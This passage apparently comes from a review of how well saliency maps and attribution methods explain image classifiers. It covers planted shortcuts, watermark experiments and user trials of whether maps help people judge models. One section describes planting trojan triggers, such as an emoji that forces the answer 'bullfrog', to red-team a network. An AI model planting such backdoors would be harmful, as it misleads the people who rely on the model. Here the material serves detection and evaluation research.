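Their answer key may still be slightly too strict. To tell whether an area has been brightened, a network might compare it with its surroundings, even though the surroundings alone don't predict the label. A faithful map would then assign some importance to the surroundings. This could explain part of the shortfall for changes in brightness or hue, but it is a less convincing explanation for missing a watermark.

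Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. Their network detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common one, so every pixel of those colours counts equally. One version of SHAP highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive values and others negative ones, even when they were close together and similar in colour. It is hard to dispute which pixels matter in this network, but a hand-built network may not resemble a trained one. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the test as a sanity check, which can show that a method is unreliable but not that it is reliable.

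Classifiers can also rely on a planted feature to different degrees. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10%, and trains a separate classifier at each level. It measures reliance by a gap in accuracy that widens as the classifiers rely more on the block. Researchers can then check whether an attribution method's scores change with this reliance, not just whether the method finds the block.

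### Flaws the user doesn't know about

In these experiments the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. They planted three signals: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds.

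Their check on the networks is stricter than the one from 2020. They take images that the network doesn't assign to the target class, add the signal, and count how many it now assigns to that class:

spurious score = share of these images that switch to the target class when the signal is added

If the tag changes the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 out of 200 other X-rays, the score is 0.9, which shows that the signal can override the rest of the image. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

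They then added the tag to test images and compared the maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
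| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network didn't. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was slightly closer to "only the tag matters" for the normal network than for the defective one. Guided Backprop was the best at highlighting the tag in the defective networks, but it also had the worst false alarms.

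Some of these false alarms may be less serious than they look. A low spurious score shows that the tag rarely switched the model's answer to a particular class, but the tag could still have shifted the class scores a little. A map could therefore be right to give the tag some importance, but not almost all of it.

The engineer may also have only X-rays without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of such images from defective and normal networks, assuming that a close match gives the user no warning. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. They concluded that the maps don't reveal a signal the user doesn't already know about. By their own rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is only weak similarity, so the maps from the first three methods did differ. But the engineer has no normal network for comparison, and a different-looking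 map of a hand doesn't suggest a hospital tag. The maps therefore don't help the engineer find the defect, though they may still be faithful, since a correct map may have nothing to show when the tag is absent.

The maps did much worse on the blurred background, where their similarity to the correct answer was between 0.13 and 0.35, even though the signal was present. Blur is hard for people to notice too. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, point out that a network may detect a patient's sex in a chest X-ray or brain scan from features that people can't see. Someone inspecting the maps by eye might look straight at such a shortcut without recognising it. The paper's method instead calculates correlations across many maps to look for suspicious regions.

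*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), whose subtitle begins "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective", presents a more hopeful view of unknown signals. But the false alarms are still a problem for any user who treats a highlighted tag as proof of a defect.

### Planted triggers and an edge detector

Computer security researchers plant flaws called trojans, which make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put 12 trojans into an ImageNet network. Four of the triggers were small patches pasted onto the photograph, four were changes of visual style, and four were ordinary objects. For example, a smiley emoji made the network answer "bullfrog", and a fork made it answer "cicada".

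The success rates show how strongly the network relied on each trigger. The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images, the styles on 82% to 100%, and the ordinary objects on only 31% to 43%. Casper and colleagues used only the patches to test saliency maps, so there is strong evidence that the network used the triggers in that test.

They applied 16 attribution methods to 100 photographs that contained a patch and calculated the correlation between each map and the patch's outline. They used an edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion, the sliding-patch method, consistently beat it on both networks they tested. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did only slightly better than the edge detector on average.

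Most of the methods therefore struggled on an easy test. But the outline of the patch is an imperfect standard for scoring maps. The network might recognise the emoji by its eyes or its yellow colour, and a map that highlighted only those pixels would lose marks. Occlusion may have an advantage because it covers solid areas and so tends to produce maps shaped like patches. One of the triggers, a green star, works only on photographs of wallets, so a faithful map should also highlight the wallet to some extent.

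The test was also easier because the photographs already contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues argue that an engineer who has such photographs could find the flaw by looking at the network's answers to them. They were more interested in tools that generate images of what a network responds to, which don't need an example of the trigger. But none of those tools, used alone, helped people pick the right trigger from eight options more than half the time. Real flaws may be even harder to find, because networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly.

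### Watermarks that matter and watermarks that don't

A map that highlights a planted shortcut seems to have passed the test. But the false alarms from 2022 suggest that it might have highlighted the same thing in a network that had never learned the shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this systematically with photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs and a pale, translucent watermark. They trained the same kind of network in three settings:

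- *tied*: the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- *unrelated*: it was on half of the dogs and half of the cats
- *absent*: there was no watermark in the training images

They tested each network under all three conditions to check what it had learned. The table gives the probability that a network scores a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, where 0.5 is chance.

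| Training | Tested with tied watermark | Tested with unrelated watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the tied setting used the watermark as a shortcut. The networks in the unrelated setting performed about equally well in every test.

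Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and measured the relative importance of the watermark (RIW):

RIW = average importance of a pixel in the watermark / average importance of a pixel in the whole image

The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or about 12%. If it receives 24% of the total importance, RIW is about 2.

Clark and colleagues compared several explanations for a high RIW. If attribution methods respond to information about the class, RIW should be much higher in the tied setting. If they respond to novelty, it should be high only for networks that never saw a watermark in training. A network might also suppress the watermark, which hides part of the picture, by using the watermark's pixels to subtract it, much as a model can use a noise feature to cancel noise elsewhere. RIW should then be clearly higher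 in the unrelated setting than in the absent one. If the methods respond to salience, or how much something stands out visually, RIW should be high in all three settings whenever the watermark is present. The researchers also allowed for a mixture of these causes or none of them.

The next table gives the average RIW for cat photographs with the watermark. Without the watermark, the same area had an average RIW between 0.99 and 1.24.

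| Method | Tied | Unrelated | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The watermark received roughly twice the average importance in all three settings, and an edge detector gave it about the same importance. Across the three settings, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been tied to the class or unrelated to it explained only 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience influences the maps most, and that information and novelty contribute a little.

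In a well-known success for LRP, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used it in 2019 to find that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier did rely on the watermark, but the new results suggest that LRP might have highlighted it even if the classifier had not.

Clark and colleagues go further and say that the maps are largely independent of the model, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the absent setting, where the networks had never seen a watermark, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85 when one appeared, so it must have affected their outputs. A map that highlights the watermark is therefore partly right about the model, even though the network hadn't learned a shortcut. These networks also had the highest RIW, and when they were compared with the networks in the unrelated setting, training explained between 10% and 33% of the variation in RIW.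 The high RIW in the absent setting also makes it hard to rule out suppression, because suppression was supposed to produce a higher RIW than this setting, where the watermark's novelty could have raised it.

The comparison between the tied and unrelated settings is more convincing, because the networks behaved so differently while their maps looked so similar. But Clark and colleagues used the absolute values of the scores, which discards the evidence in their signs. A watermark that serves as a shortcut should count consistently in favour of "dog", but there is no reason to expect this of an unrelated watermark. In the tests with random weights, the signs of a map could change even when its shape didn't, so a user who looked at the signs might have been able to tell the networks apart.

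### Turning the colours round

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 meant lightest, to find out why the attribution methods highlighted the watermark. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave it more. Edges are equally strong in both codes, so the first two methods seem to depend heavily on the pixel values themselves.

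The baseline is probably part of the reason. Gradient SHAP compares the image with an all-zero image, which is black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one. A pale watermark differs a lot from black but little from white. The method therefore made a different comparison in each case, and its result may have been correct both times. That doesn't help someone looking for shortcuts, who has no reason to expect the result to depend on how the software stores black.

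A further experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not lightness had helped predict the class in training. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the changes only when lightness had been informative, as a method that detects shortcuts should.

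The networks had similar, standard designs and the attribution methods used default settings, so other networks or settings might do better. Still, finding a bright, obvious planted flaw in a map is weak evidence that the map is faithful unless the researchers also show that the flaw disappears from the map of a network that doesn't use it.

### What people relied on

In both of their later studies, Adebayo and colleagues also asked people to judge the models. In the 2020 study, 54 people, most with experience of machine learning, acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether the network was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

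The median rating for a sound network was 4 with plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Participants firmly rejected networks with random labels, a reset top layer or unfamiliar breeds to classify. Their main reason was that the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely cited the maps.

Participants were less sure about a network that had learned to recognise each breed by its background. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods, and some participants still recommended it. This time, most participants said the maps failed to highlight what they expected. This suggests that people will use maps when the predictions give them no reason for concern, although Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that people relied mainly on predictions. The study can't show how much the maps helped, because every participant saw some kind of map and the odd backgrounds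 were visible in the photographs. Participants could also check the breeds themselves, which they couldn't do with most medical scans.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants and added a group that saw no explanations. Only some participants were told that the network might rely on a spurious signal. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a user-specified concept, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table shows the median ratings.

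| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Defective, not warned | Sound, warned | Defective, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the defective network, and only when warned about spurious signals. Adebayo and colleagues call the methods ineffective, which is fair if the aim is to keep a faulty model out of a hospital. But people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the defective network one point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations didn't. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, though not enough for people to reject the network, and the warning didn't change this group's median ratings.

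## Trials of whether saliency maps help people

Whether a network is ready to sell is partly a matter of opinion. Other trials give people tasks with right and wrong answers, such as catching a classifier's mistakes or predicting its next output, and check whether saliency maps improve their results.

One argument for such trials is that developers make the maps for people to use, and a high score on a removal metric doesn't help a doctor who learns nothing from the map. Another is that researchers can check participants' answers against what the network predicted. They can't check a map's faithfulness this way, or judge it by eye, because nobody can look up which pixels a real network used. If people who have studied the maps predict the network's outputs better than people who haven't, they probably learned something about the network from the maps.

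Asking people what they think of the maps doesn't show whether the maps help them. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and notes that maps often raised people's trust in a system without improving their decisions. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without maps, 55% reported some benefit, 70% reported at least one result where maps made no difference, and 30% reported some harm. The figures overlap because one study can find all three under different conditions. Benefits were more common when people had to work out what the model was doing than when they had to classify the images themselves.

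### Accepting or rejecting the model's answer

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay volunteers to check the answers of ResNet-34, a standard image network. Each volunteer saw a photograph, the network's label for it and the network's confidence in that label, then decided whether the label was right. One group had nothing else to go on. Each of the other groups also saw one of these aids:

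- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small area that best supports the label
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph and ignores the network
- the three most similar training images with the same label

About half of the volunteers judged ImageNet photographs and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and another third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial images, with tiny changes that made the network misclassify them. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

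| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object finder | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps made almost no difference, while the training images worked significantly better than Grad-CAM or the object finder. On dog breeds, none of the aids helped, and people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or training images did significantly worse than those who saw only the network's confidence. Every group did badly on the dog breeds. The network mislabeled about two thirds of the dog photographs, so a volunteer who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

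The results also depend on the mix of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in the original dataset. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted a label whenever the network's confidence was at least 55% was right 80.8% of the time. Volunteers reached 84.8% with the confidence alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. On dog breeds, a similar rule was right 81.1% of the time. Volunteers with the confidence alone or with a heatmap did worse than that, but those with training images reached 82.9%. The training images therefore lowered accuracy only when the photographs included adversarial ones.

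Nguyen and colleagues credit the heatmaps with about half of the improvement over the automatic rule on ImageNet. But all three kinds of heatmap, including the kind that ignores the network, improved on that rule by 6 to 8 percentage points. Much of the benefit may have come from drawing people's attention to the object, which would help them name it even if they learned nothing about the network.

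The Grad-CAM maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right, but they could still be faithful. In one adversarial example, tiny changes to a photograph of a bee eater made the network label it as a lorikeet, another colourful bird. If the changes to the bird itself mattered most, a faithful map would highlight the bird, which wouldn't help a person who doesn't know what a lorikeet looks like to spot the mistake. The training images help with this task because they show what the class looks like. For lorikeets, that includes a blue and orange pattern that bee eaters lack. The success of the training images therefore isn't evidence that the maps were unfaithful.

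Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people did better on photographs where the map scored well for localisation, meaning that its highlights matched a box a person had drawn around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, three such scores correlated with people's accuracy at between 0.15 and 0.22. In every other case, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues did not test removal scores this way. The localisation scores measure plausibility, so the result is a further reason not to choose maps by their overlap with a box. The analysis covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so it can't show whether better localisation would help people catch errors.

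Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the poor results with maps. In a follow-up with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision, the five who used Grad-CAM were correct in 68.0% of their decisions, compared with 76.7% for the six who used training images.

### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation is closer to a test of whether people understand the model, because their answers count as correct when they match the model's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) collected data from 1,150 people online. The main analyses covered about 240 people for each of three image datasets, with 30 people in each group.

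In the training phase, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, and most groups also saw a map for each image. In the test phase, they predicted the model's output for seven new images, without maps. They went through both phases three times and could look back at the training examples during the tests. One group saw no maps. A control group saw maps that highlight eye-catching parts of an image without using the model, in case having any map made people pay more attention.

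Colin and colleagues withheld the maps during the test because a map can reveal the answer, for instance by where its highlights fall, without helping people understand anything. They also gave each person only one kind of map, so that practice with one kind couldn't improve their results with another.

Their usefulness score compares people who trained with maps to people who trained without them:

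usefulness after K training images = share of outputs predicted correctly with maps / share predicted correctly without maps

The overall score is the accuracy of people who trained with saliency maps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them, averaged over the three tests. A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. On one dataset, people who trained with Grad-CAM got 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% right in the three tests, and people who trained without maps got 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, so Grad-CAM's overall score on this dataset is 1.34.

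The three datasets represent different reasons for wanting an explanation:

- **Wolves and huskies:** the classifier relied on the background, like the snow detector described earlier. It was wrong about half of the images, so people couldn't succeed just by recognising the animals.
- **Leaves:** the classifier told apart two plant families whose leaves can't be distinguished by shape. Few participants would have known how to do this themselves.
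- **Foxes:** an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when. Again, half of its predictions were wrong.

| Maps seen in training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
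| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved results on the wolves and huskies, as did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on the leaves. No method helped on the foxes.

The wolf result is good evidence that at least some maps revealed something true about the classifier. People who hadn't seen maps were right only 62.9% of the time in the last test, so the classifier's reliance on the background was hard to notice from its predictions alone. The control maps didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from just having a picture to study.

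Colin and colleagues then compared the usefulness scores with the deletion score to see whether a removal metric could have predicted which maps would be useful. The relationship was weak and, if anything, better deletion scores went with lower usefulness. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on the wolves and the leaves. They suggest that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may make maps less useful.

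This goes too far, because the deletion score is an unreliable measure of faithfulness and the comparison covers only six methods per dataset. Deletion also tends to favour sharp maps, which people may find harder to read than a soft blob. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from how well it compressed as an image file. On the wolves, the simplest maps were the most useful, which fits this explanation, but on the leaves there was no clear relationship between complexity and usefulness. The study does show that a good deletion score is a poor reason to expect a map to help people.

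Colin and colleagues blame the fox result on a limit that applies to faithful maps too. A map shows where the evidence is but not which property of it matters. If a network distinguishes two kinds of fox by the shape of their ears, a map can highlight the ears, but people still have to work out whether the ears' length, width or outline makes the difference. In support of this, Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

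That explanation is plausible, but the fox task differs from the others in more than the similarity of its classes. People without maps made no lasting progress on it either, scoring 58.8% in both the first and the last test. Fifteen examples may be too few to learn when a network will confuse the two kinds of fox, with or without maps.

An earlier trial found a smaller benefit. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples, including both correct predictions and errors. Half the participants saw maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) beside the examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

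Participants with maps got 60.7% of their predictions right, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one more correct prediction across the 14 photographs. The network was wrong about 8 of the 14, so a person who always predicted an error would have scored 57.1%. Participants instead expected the network to be right in about two thirds of cases. They predicted its output correctly less than half of the time when it was wrong, which is when a developer or doctor most needs to anticipate the model.

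The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they mentioned were things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or an outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. The rest were general properties such as colour, background or image quality. This could be progress if the network relied on legs and ears. But if it also relied on contrast or lighting, the maps may have drawn people's attention away from part of the explanation, since a heatmap can't highlight the contrast of a whole photograph.

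### A map made to point to the answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to find out how much any saliency map could help. They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and gave them two tasks that developers might face.

In the first task, participants chose between two networks intended to detect trains and buses. One had learned to do this correctly, while the other had learned from mislabelled photographs and detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples, then answered 15 questions, mostly about which network was more likely to classify a given photograph correctly. In the second task, they saw a photograph with the network's prediction and judged whether blurring about a third of the image would change that prediction.

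Im and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and artificial "oracle" maps, which they drew according to simple rules instead of computing them from the network. In the first task, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if the network had detected a train or bus, and some other object if it had not. A participant who worked out the rules could tell from the maps which network was right. Some groups saw maps only with the training examples, and others saw them with the test questions too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

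| Maps | Choosing a network | Effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without maps. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but with only about six people per group, it was also too small to detect large ones. People who saw SmoothGrad maps in training had a gain of 12 percentage points on the first task, and people who had the oracle in both training and the test had a gain of 11 points on the second. Either gain could be real or due to one or two unusually good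 participants.

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the networks worked, and report that explanations made these descriptions more accurate, but this is true only of the oracle in the first task. About 42% of the people who saw it mentioned that one network tended to mistake other vehicles for trains or buses, compared with 17% of those without maps and 13% of those with real maps. In the blurring task, the maps seem to have made descriptions less accurate. If the network had found no train or bus in the original photograph, blurring didn't change its answer. About 83% of the people without maps noticed this pattern, compared with 33% of those with the oracle and 13% of those with real maps. These percentages represent very few people (17% is one person in six), but the drop from 83% to 13% is large enough to take seriously.

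The participants' answers suggest why even an oracle might not help. They had to discover its rules, and they came up with very different ones. One decided that a network was searching for long horizontal smears. People who had maps during the test also tended to interpret each map separately instead of comparing the photograph with similar training examples, so they may have missed simple patterns in the network's behaviour. A faithful map could likewise contain the answer without helping people find it.

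### When ratings, tasks and metrics disagree

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, task performance and computed metrics in one experiment. They analysed data from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps made by Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class, each with its saliency map. They estimated what percentage of that class's images the network would classify correctly, then predicted whether it would be right about each of six more photographs.

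| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

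The ratings did not distinguish between the methods. People shown Grad-CAM maps estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than both other groups, and predicted its results on single photographs significantly better than the LIME group. But Guided Backprop scored best on four of the seven metrics, including deletion.

The experiment had no group without maps, so it can compare the three methods but can't show that any of them helped. Grad-CAM's advantage may also come partly from how the maps were displayed. Following common practice, Kares and colleagues laid the Grad-CAM heatmap over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backprop maps. All participants could see the original photograph above the map, but those with Grad-CAM didn't have to match the two pictures in their heads.

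Kares and colleagues also looked for links between the metrics and people's estimates within each group. People shown Guided Backprop or LIME maps estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose maps had better deletion scores, but people shown LIME maps did worse for classes whose maps had better insertion scores. These links are weak evidence because they come from only 12 classes, which differed in many other respects. The analysis also accounted for differences between people but not between classes, so chance patterns could easily look significant.

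The paper suggests that Guided Backprop may be the better choice for regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though it calls the evidence inconclusive. Following this advice would be risky, because a good deletion score does not make up for Guided Backprop's poor results in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests.

People can also perform well with explanations they rate poorly. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) gave 136 people a language model's answers to questions about short texts, with different kinds of explanation. Some saw words that other people had marked as relevant, and others saw maps from Integrated Gradients or a version of LRP. Participants found the human-made maps more helpful than the machine-made ones. They rated Integrated Gradients lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. Yet the people who used it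 performed best, though the differences in performance between groups were not significant.

Across all groups, people who trusted the model less tended to perform better. Pafla and colleagues had arranged for half of the model's answers to be wrong, so suspicion was a good strategy. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the most suspicious people might do worst. The study gives a reason not to use trust as a measure of quality, but it doesn't show that unconvincing maps are generally better for people.

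### What a trial can show about faithfulness

A trial that finds no benefit doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or people couldn't use them. Often the task explains the result. Müller found the most consistent benefits when people had to detect a bias in the model, as with the wolves and huskies. Maps did not convincingly help people classify everyday objects, which they can recognise anyway, or estimate the age of a face, where the hard part is turning visible wrinkles into a number. A faithful map would help no more with these tasks than an unfaithful one.

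Defenders of user trials can reply that researchers should choose tasks in which success depends on knowing where to look. Researchers can also include a condition that ought to work, as Im and colleagues did with the oracle. If people fail even with that, the trial isn't evidence against the real maps.

The choice of participants also matters. At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review recruited laypeople, while 9% used experts in the subject of the images and 6% used AI experts. In one of the few comparisons by expertise, finely detailed maps helped more experienced radiologists, while the colour scheme mattered more for less experienced ones. A null result with online volunteers may therefore not apply to a hospital. Studies could instead test the people who will use the maps, but they are harder to recruit and samples can be small. Nguyen and colleagues' follow-up tested 11 researchers.

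A positive result can mislead as well, because people can get the answer from the image. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports a trial with this weakness. It showed 43 people heatmaps from four methods, each beside a partly masked copy of the photograph, and asked, "What is this object?" The methods revealed equal areas, so none could score higher by showing more of the picture, but a method could still score higher by leaving a recognisable part of the object visible. If a classifier identified wolves by the snow, a map that revealed the wolf's face would score higher than a map that correctly revealed the snow.

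*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) gave 200 people from 21 countries a harder task. They saw maps of photographs containing at least two objects and had to choose which object each map was supposed to explain. This can expose a method that highlights the same things whichever object it is supposed to explain, as Guided Backprop did with the cat and the dog. The task still assumes that a good map covers the target object, so a map that correctly showed that a network relies on tracks to detect a train might count as a failure.

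Forward simulation avoids some of this, but only if predicting the model is different from classifying the image. In the leaf task, suppose the two families differ in both their edges and their veins, and the classifier uses the edges but the map highlights the veins. People could learn to tell the families apart by the veins and so predict an accurate classifier very well, even though the map is wrong about what the classifier uses. The wolf task is a better test because the classifier was wrong half of the time, so knowing the animals did not help people predict it. Another solution is an artificial task that people cannot answer from expertise or intuition. Baer and colleagues assume that people who predict the model better than chance in such a task must have understood something about its decision rule.

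User trials usually involve paying participants, whereas removal metrics need none. Kares and colleagues calculated that they needed 174 people to detect a small to medium difference between three methods, and paid each one £6. But trials don't have to be very expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one more method at about $50 per dataset, because later researchers can reuse the existing comparison groups. That estimate is for lay volunteers who spend five to eight minutes on the task.

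*CoAX* (2026) suggests simulated participants as a cheaper supplement to human trials. These are computer models of how people reason with explanations. The paper applied them to forward simulation with tables of data on wine quality and forest cover. With 100 virtual participants per condition, it varied the number of training examples from 1 to 13 and the number of attributes from 1 to 9, which would take a great many volunteers. Such simulations could help researchers choose a design before recruiting anyone. They can't replace human trials, because a simulated participant will never misread a map in a way its designers didn't anticipate, as the person who saw horizontal smears did.

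The most serious objection is that people's performance may hardly depend on whether the map is right. Müller found that the quality of the maps had surprisingly little effect. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces about equally well with normal and distorted maps. In another, maps that highlighted sensible areas made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not the answer was correct. But in many of these studies, a low-quality map meant one that highlighted areas people consider irrelevant. Such maps were less plausible, but they may have been more faithful.

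A more direct approach is to use models whose reliance on a feature is at least roughly known. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which also introduced TCAV (the concept-based method from the study of defective networks), trained networks on photographs with captions written on them. It varied how often the captions were wrong, which affected whether a network relied on the caption or the picture. Fifty online workers then studied maps from two methods and judged whether the caption or the picture mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

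Whenever one method led people to the correct answer, the other led them to the wrong one. The same workers judged both kinds of map, so inattention alone can't explain this pattern. The two methods seem to have given people opposite impressions of the same network. But the trial can't show whether a map was wrong or people misread a correct one, because nobody had controlled how accurate the maps were.

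## An experiment that varied how correct the explanation was

Comparing existing attribution methods can't show whether accurate maps help people more than inaccurate ones, because the methods also differ in how their maps look. In the trial by Kares and colleagues, people did better with Grad-CAM's soft blobs, which may be more faithful or just easier to read.

A cleaner test needs maps that look alike and differ only in how correct they are. In a study about predicting students' performance, Wang, Zhou and colleagues had already varied the fidelity of explanations, but they measured how much people trusted the explanations. Baer and colleagues measured forward simulation instead. They drew the maps themselves, so they could control exactly how wrong each one was.

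### A classifier with a known rule

Participants saw a wavy line and had to predict whether an AI would put it in class A or class B, though there was no actual AI. The researchers generated each line by adding a bump to a random walk, using the program described in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026). The random walk had 200 points, each differing from the last by a small random amount. The bump was 30 points wide and placed at a random position. An upward bump (a peak) meant class A and a downward one (a valley) meant class B.

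The random walk produced peaks and valleys about the same size as the planted bump, so the bump was hard to find by eye. A heatmap over the line showed people where to look but didn't reveal the class, because the bump's position was unrelated to it. People still had to look at the shape of the line under the highlight. The heatmaps could therefore stay on the screen during the test, whereas Colin and colleagues had withheld theirs in case they revealed the answer.

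The researchers defined correctness as the share of the highlighted stretch that covered the bump. They lowered it by sliding the highlight to the left or right. At 70%, for instance, 21 of the 30 highlighted points were on the bump. They added the same kind of noise and smoothing at every level of correctness, so a wrong heatmap looked just as convincing as a correct one.

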